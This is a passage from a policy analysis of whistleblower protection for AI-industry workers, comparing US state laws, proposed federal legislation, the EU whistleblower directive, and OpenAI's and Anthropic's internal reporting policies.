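A difference in a single term can decide a case. Illinois and New York both protect reports of danger, but an employee who goes straight to a government agency may lose that protection in New York, though not in Illinois. Protection would be fully consistent only if the laws matched on all seven terms in the table.

| Term | What the laws would have to agree on | Could the states supply it? |
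|---|---|---|
| Persons | Whether protection covers contractors, former staff, outside testers and employees without safety duties | Yes |
| Subject | Whether a danger that breaks no law is enough, and how serious it must be | Yes |
| Recipients | Which managers and officials may receive a report, and in what order | Yes |
| Burden of proof | How much the report must have influenced the punishment, and what the employer must prove | Yes |
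| Remedies | What a worker can win, including equity, and how long she has to claim it | Mostly |
| Waiver | Whether a contract, an arbitration clause or a trade secret claim can defeat her rights | Only in part |
| Territorial reach | Which remote and travelling staff the law covers | Only in part |

Even where the answer is yes, all fifty legislatures would have to act. Some things only Congress can do:

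- let workers refuse arbitration, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state bans;
- give immunity from federal trade secret claims to someone who reports a danger that breaks no law;
- let a worker on an employer-sponsored visa stay in the country after the company fires her;
- protect a Texan whom a Texas company fires in Texas, if Texas will not.

If legislators can agree on only some terms, the most urgent are the ones a worker needs to know before she reports anything: whether the law covers her, what she may report, and to whom. The burden of proof is less urgent because her lawyer can deal with it.

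### What makes people report

Consistent laws would help little if workers kept quiet for reasons that no law addresses. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied the motives and fears of people who came forward. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group in Washington. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker usually spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, using interviews and press reports to fill in 58 fields.

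At least 26 of the 30 acted partly for moral reasons. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation, and between six and nine lost their jobs unjustly. At least 13 feared retaliation before they spoke, at least 12 doubted that anyone would act on their report, and at least 14 faced social pressure to stay quiet. All of these could be undercounts, since the sources often did not reveal what a person had worried about.

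A ban on retaliation addresses only the first of these fears directly. Beri and Baker therefore also recommend a government office for AI whistleblowers, with enough staff to follow up on reports and a service that advises people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation. That job can be large. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in fiscal year 2024 and gave awards to 47 people.

Half of the 30 whistleblowers in these cases first reported inside their organizations, but at least 25 eventually went outside. A law that protects only reports to managers, or only reports to officials, would leave many of them unprotected at one stage or the other.

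Money was a factor in at least eight cases, though only four people used legal procedures that could have paid them. Beri and Baker favor paying AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty, as the SEC does, and suggest exceeding the SEC's 10% to 30% because an AI researcher may be giving up an unusually lucrative career. No state AI law offers such a reward, nor does the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

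All 30 people reported and succeeded, so the sample cannot show what would have persuaded those who stayed silent. The cases are also famous, which probably explains why only four people sought anonymity. Anonymity may be more common in the AI industry. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, has documented six named and 16 anonymous cases from AI and large technology companies. It found that anonymous disclosures through journalists were far outpacing named ones, although American law protects few disclosures to the press.

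*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing equity or vesting. The 82% figure combines worries about safety with worries about accuracy, and an engineer who doubts a sales claim is in a different position from one who has found a biological-weapons risk. The answers about equity are more useful because they support a law that expressly treats the loss of shares as retaliation.

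*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to a podcast interview with AIWI founder Karl Koch, describes another survey, in which more than 90% of respondents could not name an organization that supports whistleblowers. About half doubted they could judge whether something they had seen was a serious cause for concern. None was confident that regulators would understand a concern and act on it effectively. A unanimous answer is more likely from a small group than from a cross-section of the industry, so the percentages may not hold more widely.

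*Call on AI companies*, a 2025 appeal by AIWI, also reports from interviews that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One said they were "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and uncomfortable about asking.

None of these figures measures how many AI workers know which law protects them. Working with Coventry University, AIWI has designed a survey that asks staff at six developers about barriers to speaking up and channels for disclosure. AIWI plans to publish a report. Until there are better numbers, the argument that a single rule would lead more people to report rests mainly on reasoning. LawAI argues that even a worker whom existing law covers might be more willing to report if she saw news of a clear new statute that described her situation.

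### A federal floor

A federal minimum would help workers most in states like Texas and Georgia, where they now have the least protection. LawAI points out that nobody can be certain where important AI companies will be in the future, which is another reason not to rely on California law.

A federal floor would make protection fully consistent only if it matched the strongest state law on every term. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not, because of its condition about the company's response, so some differences would remain.

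A single national law does not guarantee equal treatment either, as Gitau and colleagues' account of Sarbanes-Oxley shows. Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley, who wrote its whistleblower section, complained that the Labor Department had read it so narrowly that more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases were dismissed. Many of the workers lost because their employer was a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries. A new AI law would need equally clear wording about corporate groups.

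### The European Union's common minimum

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive already sets a floor of this kind. It required every member state to pass a law meeting minimum terms. Countries may protect workers more generously, but they may not use the directive as a reason to weaken protection they already had.

According to the European appendix to OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), the directive covers employees, former employees, job applicants, contractors, subcontractors, suppliers, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees, and people who help someone make a report. Workers can go directly to the authorities. The directive also protects disclosures to the media in limited circumstances, such as when earlier reports led to no appropriate action or when the public is in imminent danger.

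The directive also settles several questions that American law leaves open. Once a worker shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. No contract, including an arbitration agreement made before the dispute, can waive her rights. If she reveals a trade secret in a report that meets the directive's conditions, the disclosure is lawful.

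The directive is mainly violation-based. It protects reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, which since August 2, 2026 have included the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the directive can protect some reports about dangerous models. If LawAI's tester worked in Paris and her company released a model that helped with biological weapons, she could report the company's failure to reduce that risk as a suspected breach.

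Some countries define wrongdoing more broadly. According to OpenAI's appendix, Irish law also includes actions that endanger health, safety or the environment. A tester in Dublin might therefore have a claim even if the release complied with the AI Act.

Europe's common minimum was also slow to take effect. Member states had until December 2021 to pass their laws, and many were late. In March 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ordered Germany to pay €34 million for missing the deadline. The directive leaves penalties and much of the detail on compensation to each country, so two workers with the same rights can receive different amounts. Congress could avoid the delay, since a federal statute takes effect without each state having to pass its own law.

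### A federal ceiling and the case for variation

Only a federal ceiling would make the legal text identical in every state. A worker would need to learn only one set of rules, and her rights would not change if she moved from New York to Texas.

The usual argument for a ceiling, that companies cannot easily follow fifty different laws, has some force for safety frameworks and incident reports but much less for whistleblower protection. Bullock and Arnold observe that a bill like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act imposes no affirmative duties on companies, and a developer that never retaliates complies with every state's ban. Different state rules on internal channels and notices still add some work, though a company can reduce it by meeting the strictest version everywhere.

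How much protection workers would lose under a federal ceiling depends on where Congress sets it. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, does not cover violations of state law. States can fill that gap if the bill sets only a minimum, but a ceiling with the same omission would take away protection that workers already have.

Variation among states has also produced most of the recent improvements. New York began protecting reports of dangers that break no law in 2022, and Illinois followed in 2025. Neither state could have done so if Congress had barred states in 2021 from protecting reports of anything other than legal violations. California then tried an anonymous channel with monthly updates, and Illinois added independent auditors. Nobody yet knows which of these works best. The annual reports that California's attorney general must publish from 2027 should provide some evidence,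 but only if other states collect comparable figures.

A uniform rule could also end up weak, because more people have to agree to pass it. LawAI described SB 53 as written "to minimize controversy" even before its last amendments. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments then narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. A national bill would face the same pressures and would usually need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster. Bommasani and colleagues warn that early policy choices can shape later ones for a long time, and Sarbanes-Oxley's narrow wording on subsidiaries lasted eight years.

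However, an engineer in Texas, one of the least protective states, gains nothing from Illinois's innovations unless the Texas legislature copies them. A federal floor would give him some protection in the meantime and still let New York and Illinois experiment. The value of state experiments is therefore a poor argument against a floor, though it is a good one against a ceiling.

### What the states could do without Congress

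States can reduce the differences by copying one another's laws. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states can try new policies while working to harmonize their laws, which would also reduce developers' compliance costs.

Trade secret law shows that this can work, but slowly. The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for states, published the Uniform Trade Secrets Act in 1979. Texas adopted it only in 2013 and Massachusetts only in 2018, both with changes, and New York never has. In 2016 Congress created a federal trade secret claim, partly because state laws still differed.

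The choice of template matters even more, and Illinois's general Whistleblower Act would be a better one than California's SB 53 because it is not limited to safety staff or catastrophes. Legislators elsewhere may well copy SB 53, which two whistleblower lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government called the "high-water mark" of state protection. The lawyers also criticized it for leaving out most AI workers and for not expressly authorizing compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. Connecticut has already copied SB 53's basic design, but its law gives workers no right to sue and does not cover the danger that a model escapes human control. A state that copied the Illinois act should add California's rule of proof and New York's coverage of former employees.

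A state could also specify that its law covers remote staff. If California protected anyone punished by a decision made there, the evaluator in Austin would have a much clearer claim. But the company could still avoid the law by making the decision elsewhere.

A rule based on the company's headquarters would be harder to avoid, and a worker could check whether it covered her before she made a report. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so one amendment to California law could cover a large share of the industry's remote staff in the United States. A court might be less willing to uphold this rule if managers in Texas had fired a Texan without involving headquarters. The amendment would have to change section 1102.5 as well as SB 53, since most staff at these companies are not "covered employees" under SB 53. It would not protect SpaceX employees in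 Texas, because SpaceX has its headquarters there.

### Company policies

A company can promise all its staff the same protection without waiting for legislation. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, revised on January 12, 2026, goes further on paper than any state's AI law. It covers employees, interns, agents and contractors. They can raise any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, and "good faith" means a reasonable belief that the concern needs more attention. They don't have to show that a law was broken, and the harm doesn't have to involve a minimum number of deaths.

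OpenAI also promises that staff may report to outside authorities without telling the company first. It defines retaliation to include isolating someone or reducing her responsibilities. The evaluator in Austin, the researcher in Atlanta and an engineer with no safety duties would have the same rights as a tester in San Francisco.

OpenAI's policy has limits. It excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from its definition of retaliation, so a manager could easily defend a retaliatory bad review as honest feedback. It lists leaks to the media as misconduct. It does not treat the company's review of a safety concern as a formal investigation, and that review can end with a finding that the right people have already made the decision.

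Staff rights also depend on location. In the EU, OpenAI promises not to reveal a whistleblower's identity beyond authorized personnel without her explicit consent, unless the law requires it. Elsewhere, it promises only to limit the information to people who need to know. OpenAI applies its European terms in member states where it has 50 or more employees, but under the EU whistleblower directive, that number determines which employers need an internal reporting channel. A worker in a smaller European office is still legally protected from retaliation but might not realize it if she relies on OpenAI's European appendix.

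The larger problem is enforcement. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company has published, but warns that such policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim those rights. American technology companies routinely include a clause preserving at-will employment. AIWI found no binding language in OpenAI's policy giving workers rights beyond those in statutes.

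Whether a written policy counts as a contract depends on state law, so the same promise can again have different effects in different states. In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), New Jersey's Supreme Court held that promises in an employee manual can bind an employer unless the manual includes a clear and prominent disclaimer. New York's highest court was stricter in *Lobosco v. New York Telephone* (2001), rejecting the claim of an employee who relied on his employer's written promise not to punish people for reporting misconduct, because the manual also said it was not a contract. In Texas, under *Montgomery County Hospital District v. Brown* (1998), a promise limits an employer's right to fire at will only if the employer unequivocally shows that it intends to give up that right. The evaluator in Austin, who most needs OpenAI's promise, would therefore have great difficulty enforcing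 it.

A company's failure to follow its own policy can be useful evidence. If OpenAI ignored its procedures before firing a worker in Chicago, she could use that in a lawsuit under Illinois law to challenge its stated reason for firing her. The Austin evaluator may be unable to bring a similar lawsuit.

Anthropic's policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers suspected failures to comply with the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments for powerful models. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published. Reports go to the executive in charge of the safety policy, or to the company's president if they concern that executive. The published policy would not cover a tester who believed a release was dangerous even though it met the company's commitments. However,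 outside research partners seem able to use the channel, and Anthropic promised to monitor how well the system works, which AIWI considered a first among frontier developers.

Company policies could therefore give each company's staff the same rights in every state while leaving large differences between companies. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their policies, so their staff and the public could not compare them.

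Workers also have reason to be cautious about internal channels. AIWI cites figures showing that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. Such people would make up most retaliation cases even if every route were equally risky, because most whistleblowers start inside the company, including about 75% of those who succeeded at the SEC. The figure still shows that an internal channel without enforceable protection can leave many people exposed. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's latest firings show the danger of relying on companies to police themselves.

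A company that wanted its promise to be legally binding could put it in every employment contract, state that it overrides the at-will clause, and let workers enforce it in court. A large developer could also include the promise in the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to follow. Breaking the promise would then probably violate California law, and the attorney general could seek a penalty, but a fired worker would still need a contract or statute that she could enforce herself to win back her job.
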